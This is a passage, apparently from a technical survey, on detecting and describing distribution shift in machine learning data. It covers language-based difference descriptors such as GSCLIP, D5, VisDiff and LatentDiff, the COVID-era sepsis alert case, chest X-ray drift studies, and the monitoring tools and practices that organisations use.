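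Adding GPT-2 made the right label harder to find. The next table shows how often a correct sentence was among the first five. In the synonym columns, a sentence also counts as correct if it uses a synonym of the label. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-2's sentences with ones built from the most frequent words on Wikipedia.

| Candidates | Objects, exact label | Objects, with synonyms | Attributes, exact label | Attributes, with synonyms |
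|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 63% | – | 71% | – |
| Templates and GPT-2 | 46% | 54% | 29% | 40% |
| Templates and Wikipedia words | 38% | 42% | 15% | 22% |

Zhu and colleagues take the fall from 63% to 46% as a sign that GPT-2 writes better explanations than the templates, because its sentences rank higher. Some may well be better, but a false sentence that outranks the correct one lowers the score just as much, and the paper reports no human check of whether the top-ranked GPT-2 sentences were true.

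There is reason to doubt many of them because GPT-2 has no access to the images. It completes a sentence about cats from what people usually write about cats. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, show how this can mislead. A language model given only the word "strawberry" describes the fruit as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, is a colourless line drawing. When CLIP classified ImageNet photographs using only such descriptions, without the objects' names, it was right 15.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 19.4% when the researchers used images to choose from the same pool of descriptions.

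### A yes-or-no test for every sentence

GSCLIP runs thousands of tests of the kind its paper criticises. With GPT-2, it checks 3,700 sentences for each main object, plus those from the templates. At a significance level of 0.05, an average of 185 of the 3,700 would pass even if nothing had changed. Someone who randomly split one collection of cat photographs in half could therefore expect a long list of explanations for a shift that does not exist.

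Sorting by p-value does not solve this. If the 3,700 tests were independent, the smallest p-value would typically be about 0.0002 even without a shift, which looks convincing if you ignore the number of sentences tested. But the tests are not independent, because CLIP gives sentences about grass, lawns and gardens similar embeddings. The expected number of false explanations is still 185, but they tend to occur in groups. If one set of images happens to have more green backgrounds, dozens of related sentences could score well and seem to confirm each other.

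The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.000014. Zhu and colleagues applied no correction for the number of sentences, and they reported no experiment on pairs of sets without a shift. They also did not test whether the sentences help anyone understand a data set or choose new training images. A simple precaution would be to run an ordinary two-sample test first and show the sentences only if it detects a shift, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their ranked images.

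Even a true sentence omits the direction of the shift, which an operator needs. Because step 3 removes the sign and the t-test detects differences in either direction, "a photo of a cat with grass" could mean that grass has become more common or rarer.

### Proposals from the data: two systems for text

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) published a similar system for text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, five months before the GSCLIP paper. It generates proposals from the data by showing GPT-3 five texts from each group and prompting it to complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". It repeats this with different texts until it has 60 proposals. Because the groups may overlap, some samples contain only texts that a domain classifier confidently assigns to one group.

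The checker is a question-answering model called UnifiedQA. It receives one text from each group and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The program asks about 400 random pairs, then swaps the two texts and asks again, since the model might favour whichever comes first. If the share of "yes" answers is y in the original order and y′ after the swap, the score is

(y − y′ + 1) / 2

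With 75% before the swap and 15% after it, the score is 0.80. A description that fits both groups equally well scores 0.5. Unlike GSCLIP's p-value, this score shows how well a description separates the groups and in which direction.

The benchmark consists of 54 pairs of text groups that people had already described. The researchers rated the five best descriptions from each version of the system without knowing which version had written them. The table shows how often at least one of the five meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human description.

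| Version | Success within five descriptions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no checker | 7% |
| The same model with the checker | 31% |
| The same, after training GPT-3 on 302 example descriptions | 61% |
| The same, with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 | 76% |

The checker alone raised the rate from 7% to 31%, so GPT-3's initial descriptions were mostly poor but included some good ones. The 76% figure is based on lenient scoring, which allows five attempts and counts near misses. The top-ranked description had the same meaning as a human one for only 13 of the 54 pairs (24%), and at least a close meaning for 59%.

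Some of the descriptions proved useful. Several research groups had used one collection of sentences to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing. The system described the "objective" sentences as film plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. When the researchers reread the original paper, they found that the sentences had been collected in exactly this way. In another collection, the system reported that spam messages contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a spam filter trained on that collection ten of their own messages with links. The filter classified all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed. Testing a description on the model as a hypothesis, as they did here, is a good way to use it.

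Two groups of texts usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may not matter to the user. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces D5, a system that lets the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. D5 adds the goal to the instructions for the language model that proposes descriptions. A version of the language model Flan-T5 then judges whether each description is true of each text, and D5 discards descriptions with a p-value above 0.001. With 60 candidates, about 0.06 would pass by chance, compared with 185 in GSCLIP. The real figure for D5 is probably somewhat higher, because it checks descriptions on the same half of the data it used to propose them.

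The researchers tested D5 on 300 artificial problems, each with one relevant difference and one distraction. For example, one group of texts might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French, while the user asks only about the topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system named the right difference in 27% of the problems. Without the user's goal it did so in 15%, without the checker in 8%, and without either in 5%.

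### VisDiff: proposals from captions

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, extended data-driven proposals to images. Their system, VisDiff, draws 20 images from each set and captions them with a model called BLIP-2. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and proposes ten concepts that are more common in the first set. Three rounds, each with new samples, produce 30 proposals. VisDiff needs no labels or templates, and GPT-4 bases its proposals on what the photographs show, as far as the captions mention it.

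CLIP then calculates how similar every image is to each proposed phrase. VisDiff ranks the phrases by AUROC, the probability that a random image from the first set is more similar to the phrase than a random image from the second. A value of 0.5 means that the phrase does not separate the sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. VisDiff removes phrases if a t-test at the 0.05 level finds no significant difference in similarity between the two sets.

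The benchmark contains 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 compared each description with the known difference and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On a sample of 200 descriptions, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average human score. The table covers the 150 pairs that the researchers collected from the web.

| Pairs of image sets | Example | First description | Best of five |
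|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on the road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | people practising yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |
| Hard, without the CLIP check | – | 54% | 68% |

VisDiff's first description scores about 75% on average across all 187 pairs. When people looked at the same sets and wrote down the differences they saw, usually one or two, they included the known answer 76% of the time. The scoring rules differ, but the results suggest that VisDiff does about as well as a person on this benchmark.

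These pairs are much cleaner than a real shift, since nearly every image in one set shows yoga and nearly every image in the other shows meditation. To make the hard pairs more realistic, Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between the sets. When about 70% of the images in each set were still the right kind, the first description scored 49%, compared with 63% for unmixed sets.

When they shuffled the sets until no difference remained, the score fell to nearly zero. They attribute this to the filter, which removes invalid differences. But the score counts only correct answers, so a system that always returned a false description would also get zero. With 30 proposals and a significance level of 0.05, up to 1.5 false ones would pass on average.

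The researchers also used VisDiff to compare ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later test set collected to resemble the ImageNet photographs as closely as possible. Models trained on ImageNet were nevertheless 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2. VisDiff's top description of the new images was "photos taken from Instagram". The researchers suggest that the newer photographs date from the years when Instagram was growing rapidly and that this change in style may have lowered accuracy. The dates are consistent with this explanation, but nobody measured whether models are less accurate on photographs in that style.

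The researchers also used VisDiff to compare the images that two ImageNet classifiers had both classified wrongly with those they had classified correctly. The top descriptions involved people interacting with objects and "humanized object items". The researchers then used a separate program to find images with people. The two classifiers were 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points less accurate on these images than on images without people. This kind of comparison requires labels, but the descriptions it produces relate to the classifiers' errors.

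### LatentDiff: changes in a few images

In the Oregon State study, the planted changes affected a tenth of the new photographs, and a real shift may affect fewer. VisDiff's proposer can easily miss such a change because it receives only 20 images per set in each round. A sample of 20 contains no surfboard about 36% of the time if 5% of the images have one, and about 82% of the time if 1% do. The CLIP check covers all the images, but it can rank only the descriptions that the proposer has produced.

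Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) designed LatentDiff for this problem. It uses every image rather than starting from a random sample. It computes each image's CLIP representation and passes it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as stripes. For each feature, LatentDiff compares the distribution of response strengths in the two sets, then ranks the features by the size of the difference. It labels each feature with the closest words from a list of 20,000 common English words.

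The dictionary is a fixed list of concepts, so it has gaps. LatentDiff therefore also estimates a density ratio, as Olson and colleagues did, to find the ten images most typical of each set. BLIP-2 captions only these images, and GPT-5-mini describes the difference. This step resembles VisDiff's proposer, except that LatentDiff chooses the images because they differ.

The researchers built a benchmark called Noisy-Diff from pairs of sets of everyday photographs. Both sets in a pair might show dogs in many settings, but dogs with surfboards appear only in one and dogs with motorcycles only in the other. These distinguishing images make up between 5% and about 50% of a set. A separate language model measures how similar the system's description is to the correct label, and a score of 1 means they have the same meaning.

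| System | Average similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| GSCLIP, with the 20,000-word list | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, dictionary features only | 0.55 |
| LatentDiff, features and captions combined | 0.68 |

In one case, LatentDiff answered "pasture" where the correct label was "horse", and the similarity was 0.58, so an average of 0.55 means that the answers were often related to the change without naming it. The measure probably puts VisDiff at a disadvantage, because the correct labels are one or two words and VisDiff produces phrases. However, VisDiff's scores also tended to fall as the special images became rarer, while those of the dictionary features hardly changed. VisDiff took 5.4 hours for these comparisons, and LatentDiff took about one hour.

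On the harsher test of exact matches, one of LatentDiff's first five answers contained the correct word for 23.9% of the Noisy-Diff pairs, against 12.2% for GSCLIP. Flora and colleagues also ran LatentDiff on MetaShift with GSCLIP's 66 candidate labels, where it found a correct label within five tries for 72% of the pairs, against GSCLIP's 63%. GSCLIP's drop from 63% to 12.2% shows how much it had depended on a short list that was sure to contain the answer, although the Noisy-Diff pairs are also harder.

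LatentDiff is fast enough for very large comparisons. The researchers split more than a million ImageNet photographs into two halves and removed a different category from each. Computing the representations took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The average similarity was 0.41. The system returned "builder" for a missing category of buildings and "armor" for protective coverings. The connection is clear to someone who already knows the missing category, but "builder" might lead anyone else to think that construction workers were missing.

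### Pedestrians in Boston and Singapore

A photograph of a street contains dozens of objects, so a caption of the whole scene may leave out the one that matters. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (September 2026), Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues adapted VisDiff to images from self-driving cars. Their program crops the image around each pedestrian or vehicle, keeps some of the surroundings, and marks the object with a red box.

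The proposer is Qwen3-VL, an open model that can process many images at once, so it does not need captions. The checker, SigLIP 2, compares images with text much as CLIP does. The benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, has 320 pairs of image sets built from web searches, the labels in existing driving data, and driving images that a version of CLIP selected by keyword. The researchers also tested a version without a separate checker, in which Qwen3-VL processes 100 images from each set and ranks its own proposals.

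| Version | Web images | Driving images selected by label | Driving images selected by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from images, with checker | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Proposals from captions, with checker | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Proposals from images, no separate checker | 64% | 53% | 49% |

These scores are for the first description. Working from captions no longer has the advantage it had in VisDiff. The separate checker still helps, especially when some images do not fit the description of their set.

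Truetsch and colleagues then shuffled each pair of sets completely, a control that the GSCLIP paper lacks. The version without a checker still named the original difference in 35% of cases, even though the two sets were now statistically identical. They suggest that the model recognised two kinds of image within the mixture and reported them as a difference between the sets, which they call a false positive. The 35% counts only answers that matched the original difference, so any other false answers would add to it. With the checker, the share of matching answers fell towards zero, because SigLIP 2 averages over all the images in each set.

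They also diluted the sets by adding similar images to both. Accuracy held up until about half the images were added ones, then dropped quickly. No version could reliably describe very rare differences, but rare objects matter in traffic. One driving collection has 784,444 labelled vehicles, of which 42 are ambulances. Three random samples of 20 vehicles would together include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time.

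The researchers compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston, as a company might before sending its cars to a new city. Five of the eight highest-ranked descriptions concerned construction, such as "people wearing work vests". Another was "people wearing t-shirts", which fits Singapore's average temperature of 27.8°C, compared with 11.0°C in Boston. The researchers found support for all eight in the data's labels or in public statistics. An engineer could use these descriptions to test how well the car detects construction workers and collect more images of them if necessary. Zhu and colleagues found that yes-or-no monitors lacked this kind of guidance.

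The sentences don't show how small the differences are. The lowest-ranked of the eight had an AUROC of about 0.54, so a random pedestrian from Singapore fits the description better than one from Boston only about 54% of the time. "People wearing t-shirts" sounds like a description of most people in one city. An operator needs the score or, better, the share of images in each set that fit the description.

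### Using the words to help the model

Gare and colleagues described distribution shifts in words and also partly corrected for them. To describe a shift, they averaged CLIP's similarity between the images in a collection and each word in a large pool of attributes, then subtracted ImageNet's averages from the shifted collection's. For ImageNet-Sketch, the words that rose most included "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon". For ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic versions of ImageNet objects, they included "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed", which matches its makers' description.

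CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a strawberry". The researchers added the rising words to these sentences, for example "A cartoon photo of a strawberry". Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 56.2% to 59.3% on ImageNet-R, without any labels from the shifted collections. The gains are small, but they are direct evidence that a description in words can improve a model's predictions.

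Subtracting averages always ranks some word first, even if nothing has changed, so this method also needs a separate test for whether there is a shift. Its words come from a fixed pool, which may not suit a specialised field.

### Fluent but false descriptions

A description such as "mentions lack of legroom" reads like a finding whether it is true, exaggerated or the product of chance, while a p-value more obviously needs interpretation.

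The most careful check of such sentences comes from Zhong and colleagues, who ran D5 on 675 real comparisons and got 3,296 descriptions. They chose 21 that seemed relevant and likely to hold up, and paid people about $1,500 to judge them on texts that had not been given to the system. Because they were running several tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among those that passed to 10%. Thirteen of the 21 passed. The other eight may include true differences too small to detect with fewer than 200 texts, but the researchers had picked all 21 partly because they expected them to pass.

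The checking model also overestimated differences. It rated complaints about legroom as 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary than in reviews of Air Canada itself, while the human judges put the difference at 16 points. In the five examples that the paper discusses in detail, the model's estimate was between 1.4 and 3 times the human one. Across all 13, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, so the model's scores are a reasonable guide to which descriptions to check first but a poor measure of how large each difference is.

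Other errors come from the proposer. GPT-3 described a group of questions as containing "a word that rhymes with 'tree'", when they were all questions about an entity. GPT-4 once proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which describes BLIP-2's captions rather than the photographs. The checker can also rank a sentence that is too narrow above a better one. In a comparison of birds with aeroplanes, CLIP ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight", because a few images with very high scores can distort the ranking.

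An accurate description of a difference can still mislead readers about its cause. One D5 finding is that women mention children or family more often than men when they write about happy moments. Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people of any kind more often, so the finding does not show that family matters more to them. They add that human judges who associate women with family could create such a difference through their ratings.

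### Changes that words capture poorly

The proposer misses some changes because the captions leave them out. VisDiff failed to tell cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because BLIP-2 described both in general terms. Better captions reduce this problem but don't remove it. *CaptionQA* (2025) measured how much information captions lose by asking models questions about images, then asking the same questions with only the model's own caption available. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly with the image, and the score was about nine percentage points lower with its caption. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the single-image captions given to VisDiff's proposer with a graph describing each whole set, which improved results in five of six comparisons.

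The check can miss other changes. CLIP is poor at judging position, so it tends to give a low rank to a correct description such as "a plant to the left of the couch". The VisDiff benchmark contains hardly any differences in position, size or image quality, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a method handles the blur, noise or new camera angle that a monitor often has to detect. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that general models may not work well in unfamiliar fields such as medical imaging. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts their design to radiology images.

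The slanted sixes in MNIST show a different difficulty. The shift is easy to describe ("the sixes lean to the right"), but Rabanser and colleagues saw it only in averages of many digits. A caption for a single image would probably just read "a handwritten six".

A short sentence also describes only one difference. If a shift changes the lighting, the season and the kinds of vehicle together, each change needs its own sentence, and none shows how the three are connected. Zhong and colleagues suggest combining several descriptions, but they note that people know more than they can put into words. An experienced radiologist may see that the images from a new scanner look different without being able to say how.

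Even when a sentence fits, people may not agree on what it means. Zhong and colleagues cite research in which people from different social backgrounds disagreed about which sentences were offensive. Two moderators may both accept a monitoring tool's report that comments have become "more offensive" but have different comments in mind.

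## Shift monitoring in live use: a hospital sepsis model and production surveys

Researchers created or selected most of the shifts described so far, so they knew what had changed before they ran a monitor. In March 2020, COVID-19 brought hospitals a shift that nobody had planned. Their patient populations changed within weeks, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

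### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, built the model, and many hospitals use it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. At Michigan, staff received an alert when the score reached 6.

Nurses raised the problem by reporting alerts "at levels that felt untenable", recalled Karandeep Singh, a doctor who heads the hospital's committee on clinical AI (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the hospital itself). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), reports that the committee then decided to take the model out of use. The alerts stopped in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted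 its first COVID-19 patient.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
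| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks into the pandemic, hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, yet the sepsis model produced 43% more alerts. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while results varied more among smaller ones.

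The reason for the higher share of patients setting off alerts is less clear. Finlayson and colleagues attribute "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and add that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first change is a covariate shift and the second is a concept shift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to set off an alert. That could explain the higher share even if the model was as accurate as before.

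Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues present the case as a model failing because of a shift, and they may be right, but neither paper reports how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts can be a problem when staff have no time to respond. The hospitals had also designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis, and those procedures may not suit a patient with a viral infection.

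### What an automatic alarm would have added

An automatic alarm could have warned the hospital earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A monitor with a limit of 12% would have raised an alarm two weeks after the first case, perhaps a week before Michigan stopped the alerts. This estimate is generous because the limit is chosen in hindsight and the figures are averages over 24 hospitals. The choice of which quantity to monitor also matters. One week after the first case, the total number of alerts was slightly lower than before because the fall in patient numbers outweighed the rise in the share.

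The alarm would not have shown whether the alerts were still correct. Clinicians would have had to examine a sample of the flagged patients to find out. But the committee also had to consider how many alerts the staff could handle, and a simple count measures the alert load directly. Singh told Piatek that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

Staff at the hospital knew about the pandemic without a statistical test. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals monitor events as well as data. Under their checklist, a governing committee tracks new equipment, software and patient groups, and doctors and nurses report when a model's predictions stop matching their own judgement. The committee should make reporting easy and tell staff what happened to their reports.

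Many of the listed causes are planned changes that someone knows about before they affect the data. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision, which stored identical measurements slightly differently. They also cite a study of more than 18 million insured adults around the time of a change in the official diagnosis codes. One in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% at once. A monitor might have detected either change, but the IT department could have identified the cause beforehand.

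### Chest X-rays before and during the pandemic

Performance can also hold steady while the data change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, from 2016 to 2020. The researchers replayed these records after the fact, so nobody had to respond to an alarm.

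Their classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They tracked its performance mainly by how reliably patients with a finding scored higher than patients without it (the AUROC), averaged over the findings. The correct labels came from a program that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Three monitors that didn't use labels ran MMD tests. One used 512 numbers from an autoencoder, another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third used both.

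To detect shift during the pandemic, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a month in between. When too few patients came in, they waited until they had enough images. The AUROC barely changed, but the combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The change was obvious to radiologists, who suddenly saw many more patients with cloudy patterns in both lungs.

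Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that performance is a poor indicator of whether the data have shifted. Most hospitals care more about whether a shift in the data means that performance has dropped. In this study it did not, which counts against the data tests. But performance was the study's only measure of harm, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings it covered. A classifier can rank patients correctly on all 14 without revealing that a new disease has arrived.

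In further experiments with 4,000 images per sample, the researchers replaced part of the target data with images from a single group of patients. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used patients over 65. They found this difference hard to explain and worried that such monitors protect some groups less well than others. Part of the difference comes from how common each group already was. Young adults made up 6% of the patients, so replacing 5% of the images nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share only to about 73%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the test detected added inpatients, who were 57% of the total, more easily than added outpatients, who were 19%.

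Sample size mattered as well. With 4,000 images, the test detected an increase in male patients once the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, no matter how many men they added. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, so a warning may come too late.

The performance monitor lost information by averaging scores across findings. When the researchers added patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking every finding separately is more sensitive but produces many noisy numbers for someone to read.

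In this study, the data tests are most useful for checking whether the labelled sample still represents the patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital where 90% of patients are men, and which checks the model's results for 90 men and 10 women each month. If the model makes 7 false alarms among the men and 2 among the women, the rate is 9%, within the hospital's limit of 10%. If 90% of patients were women instead, but the hospital went on checking 90 men and 10 women, the measured rate would stay at 9% while the true rate rose to about 19%. (The paper gives these rates as 9.8% and 23%, which do not follow from its counts.) A test on the inputs would detect the mismatch between the sample and the patients.

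Kore and colleagues consider data tests unnecessary for safety when labels are prompt and reliable. They also write that no automatic method can be trusted to find the cause of a shift. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a later study of chest X-ray monitoring, addresses what to do when monitors disagree. It examines which kind of change each one detects and what action that justifies.

### What monitoring tools return

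Organisations can buy or download software for all this, but much of its output is still the kind that Zhu and colleagues criticised in 2022. The documentation for the DataEval library, *Distribution Shift*, states that each detector for whole batches returns a p-value and a "binary drift flag". Users can choose among several tests, of which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the standard one. The Mann-Whitney test handles outliers better because it compares ranks, but it misses a sensor whose readings have become more scattered around the same median. The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to extreme values, so it may raise alarms about rare readings that do not affect the model.

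One detector deals with trivial alarms in an unusual way. It trains an autoencoder on the source images and tests whether new images are harder to rebuild. However many images the batch contains, the formula never counts more than 75:

z = (average new error − average source error) / (standard deviation / √75)

At the 0.05 level, the alarm therefore requires a rise of about 0.19 standard deviations. With 10,000 images and no cap, a rise of 0.016 would be enough. The cap sets a minimum size for the shift, but it also means that the 0.05 level no longer matches the false alarm rate. In a large batch, chance alone almost never produces a rise of 0.19, so the false alarm rate is far below 5%.

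DataEval can give an operator some detail beyond an alert that the data has shifted. Some detectors divide the data into consecutive blocks, which helps to show when a shift began. Others score individual images, and the autoencoder can mark the part of an image that it failed to reconstruct. Another detector tracks the model's uncertainty, so a change in lighting won't trigger it if the model's predictions stay as confident as before.

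Banks and payment companies often use a simpler number, the population stability index. It divides a quantity into bins and compares the source share p of each bin with the target share q:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

An index above 0.2 usually counts as a significant shift. It is 0.24 for the five income bands used earlier to explain DataShiftExplorer, so the lender would get an alarm. For the sepsis alerts, with "alert" and "no alert" as the two bins, it is only 0.10 three weeks after the first case and 0.14 after five weeks. A limit of 0.2 would have missed a change that nurses found unbearable. Finer score bands could only raise the index, so a monitor on the full scores might have done better. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, objects that such limits are set by habit and have no known error rates.

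Some tools estimate the model's performance instead. NannyML, an open-source program, does this by averaging the model's confidence in its predictions. If a model gives its predictions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it should be right about 80% of the time. This works as long as the probabilities match how often the model is right. Solozobov points out that under concept shift they no longer match, and the estimate is then usually too high.

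### Who does the work after detection

Most of the automation ends once a tool raises an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on monitoring in real organisations, of which 37 are academic publications and the other 57 are mostly preprints and the websites of monitoring tools. The review divides monitoring into six stages.

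| Stage | Typical work | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choosing measures, reference data and limits | Mostly manual, with some help for reference data and limits |
| Observe | Collecting inputs, outputs and logs | Partly or fully automatic |
| Detect | Running tests and comparing results with limits | Mostly automatic |
| Notify | Sending alerts, writing reports, showing charts | Automatic for alerts, less so for the rest |
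| Analyse | Reading logs, examining subgroups, finding the cause | Manual or partly automatic |
| Respond | Blocking outputs, retraining the model | Automatic for blocking, partly or fully for retraining |

The most often reported difficulty, mentioned by 31 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a fault. A change in a model's predictions may start in the incoming data, the preparation of that data, the servers or the application around the model. None of the sources monitored every layer of the system. Only two monitored concept shift, fewer than for any other property.

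There is little evidence that these products work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live use. The review covers only methods developed or used in practice, which excludes most of the experiments in earlier sections, so its figures describe the tools that organisations are offered. Published tests mostly measure detection or speed, and few examine whether the monitor improved anyone's decisions.

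*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning in 11 countries. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in use: 47% of all participants used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on users' complaints and comments, and 2% combined these approaches. The choice of approach did not vary visibly with experience. Only 16% said they usually found and fixed a problem in less than a day, and about 40% said they needed three days or more.

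The same survey casts some doubt on the idea that operators mainly want explanations. Participants could choose several improvements to monitoring tools. Automatic setup received 19% of the choices, better performance monitoring 18%, and recommended fixes 12%. Explanations of problems and their causes came last with 7%, even though finding the cause was the most common difficulty in the review. Perhaps people would rather have the fix than the explanation, although a good fix usually depends on knowing the cause. The sample also may not be representative, since participants were recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and 35% were in Pakistan.

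### Alarm fatigue and measured false alarms

People who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore every alarm. Participants in the 2025 survey complained of this, and one described "dealing with noisy alerts" while trying to keep dashboards useful. Only about a third of participants answered the question about difficulties, and the survey did not count false alarms. Singh's team did not measure fatigue among the nurses.

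Even a well-calibrated monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose the daily test described at the beginning, with its 18 or so false alarms a year, detects 80% of harmful shifts, and four such shifts occur in a year. It raises about three correct alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Sepsis models have the same problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one at the chosen threshold, in a hospital population where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. These are the medical model's errors and don't measure how well a shift monitor works, but nurses may already be coping with such false alerts before any shift occurs.

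In principle, a team can measure the share of correct alarms in live use simply by recording what each investigation found. Published figures for shift monitors are rare, but *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) gives them for a related task, predicting hardware failures among more than 10,000 graphics processors. The operators chose a strict threshold because every false alarm caused costly work, and they kept only the earliest confident alert for each machine within 48 hours. In one month the system raised 50 alerts, of which engineers confirmed 40. The paper does not report how many failures the system missed, because the total number of failures is confidential, but a strict threshold usually means missing more.

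Merging repeated alerts would help shift monitors too. If a lender's new advertising campaign changes who applies for three months, a daily test may raise 90 alarms about one event. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists this among the problems existing tools have not yet solved.

### Scenarios written by experts

An engineer on call may look after dozens of models that other teams built, and may not know what a sudden fall in customers' average age means, though someone in marketing might know at once. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose collecting such knowledge in advance.

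In one example, a web shop uses customers' ages and recent page visits to predict which of them will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger but the prediction rule still holds. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers visit different pages and begin to leave, and the rule fails. A monitor that checks only the inputs raises an alarm in both cases.

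In Expert Monitoring, engineers interview colleagues and examine past failures to list scenarios. Each one describes an event, its likelihood, how long its effects should last, how it would change the inputs and, optionally, what to do. The expert gives each expected change as an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. For the shop's own campaign, this might be an average age of 18 with a standard deviation of one year.

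After an alarm, the program calculates how well each scenario predicted the new data and divides this by how well a model of the training data predicted them. It shows the engineer the result, called a Bayes factor, for each scenario. The same calculation can compare two scenarios. Suppose a discount for university staff and students would bring the average age to 25, with a spread of five years. If the observed average is 18.5, the data favour the youth campaign by a factor of about 10. If it is 21, they favour the university discount by a factor of about 13, because the first expert was so sure the average would be 18. A wrong estimate does less damage when the expert admits to being unsure, a pattern Leest and colleagues also found in their simulations.

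This gives the engineer a likely cause and a response, which hardly any of the other systems offer. But the program can choose only from the list, and few hospitals would have listed a global pandemic in 2019. It also can't distinguish between two events that change the inputs in the same way, even if only one of them makes the model wrong. Leest and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated scenarios and left it to later studies to find out whether experts can describe real events precisely enough and whether engineers find the results helpful.

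### Monitoring language model services

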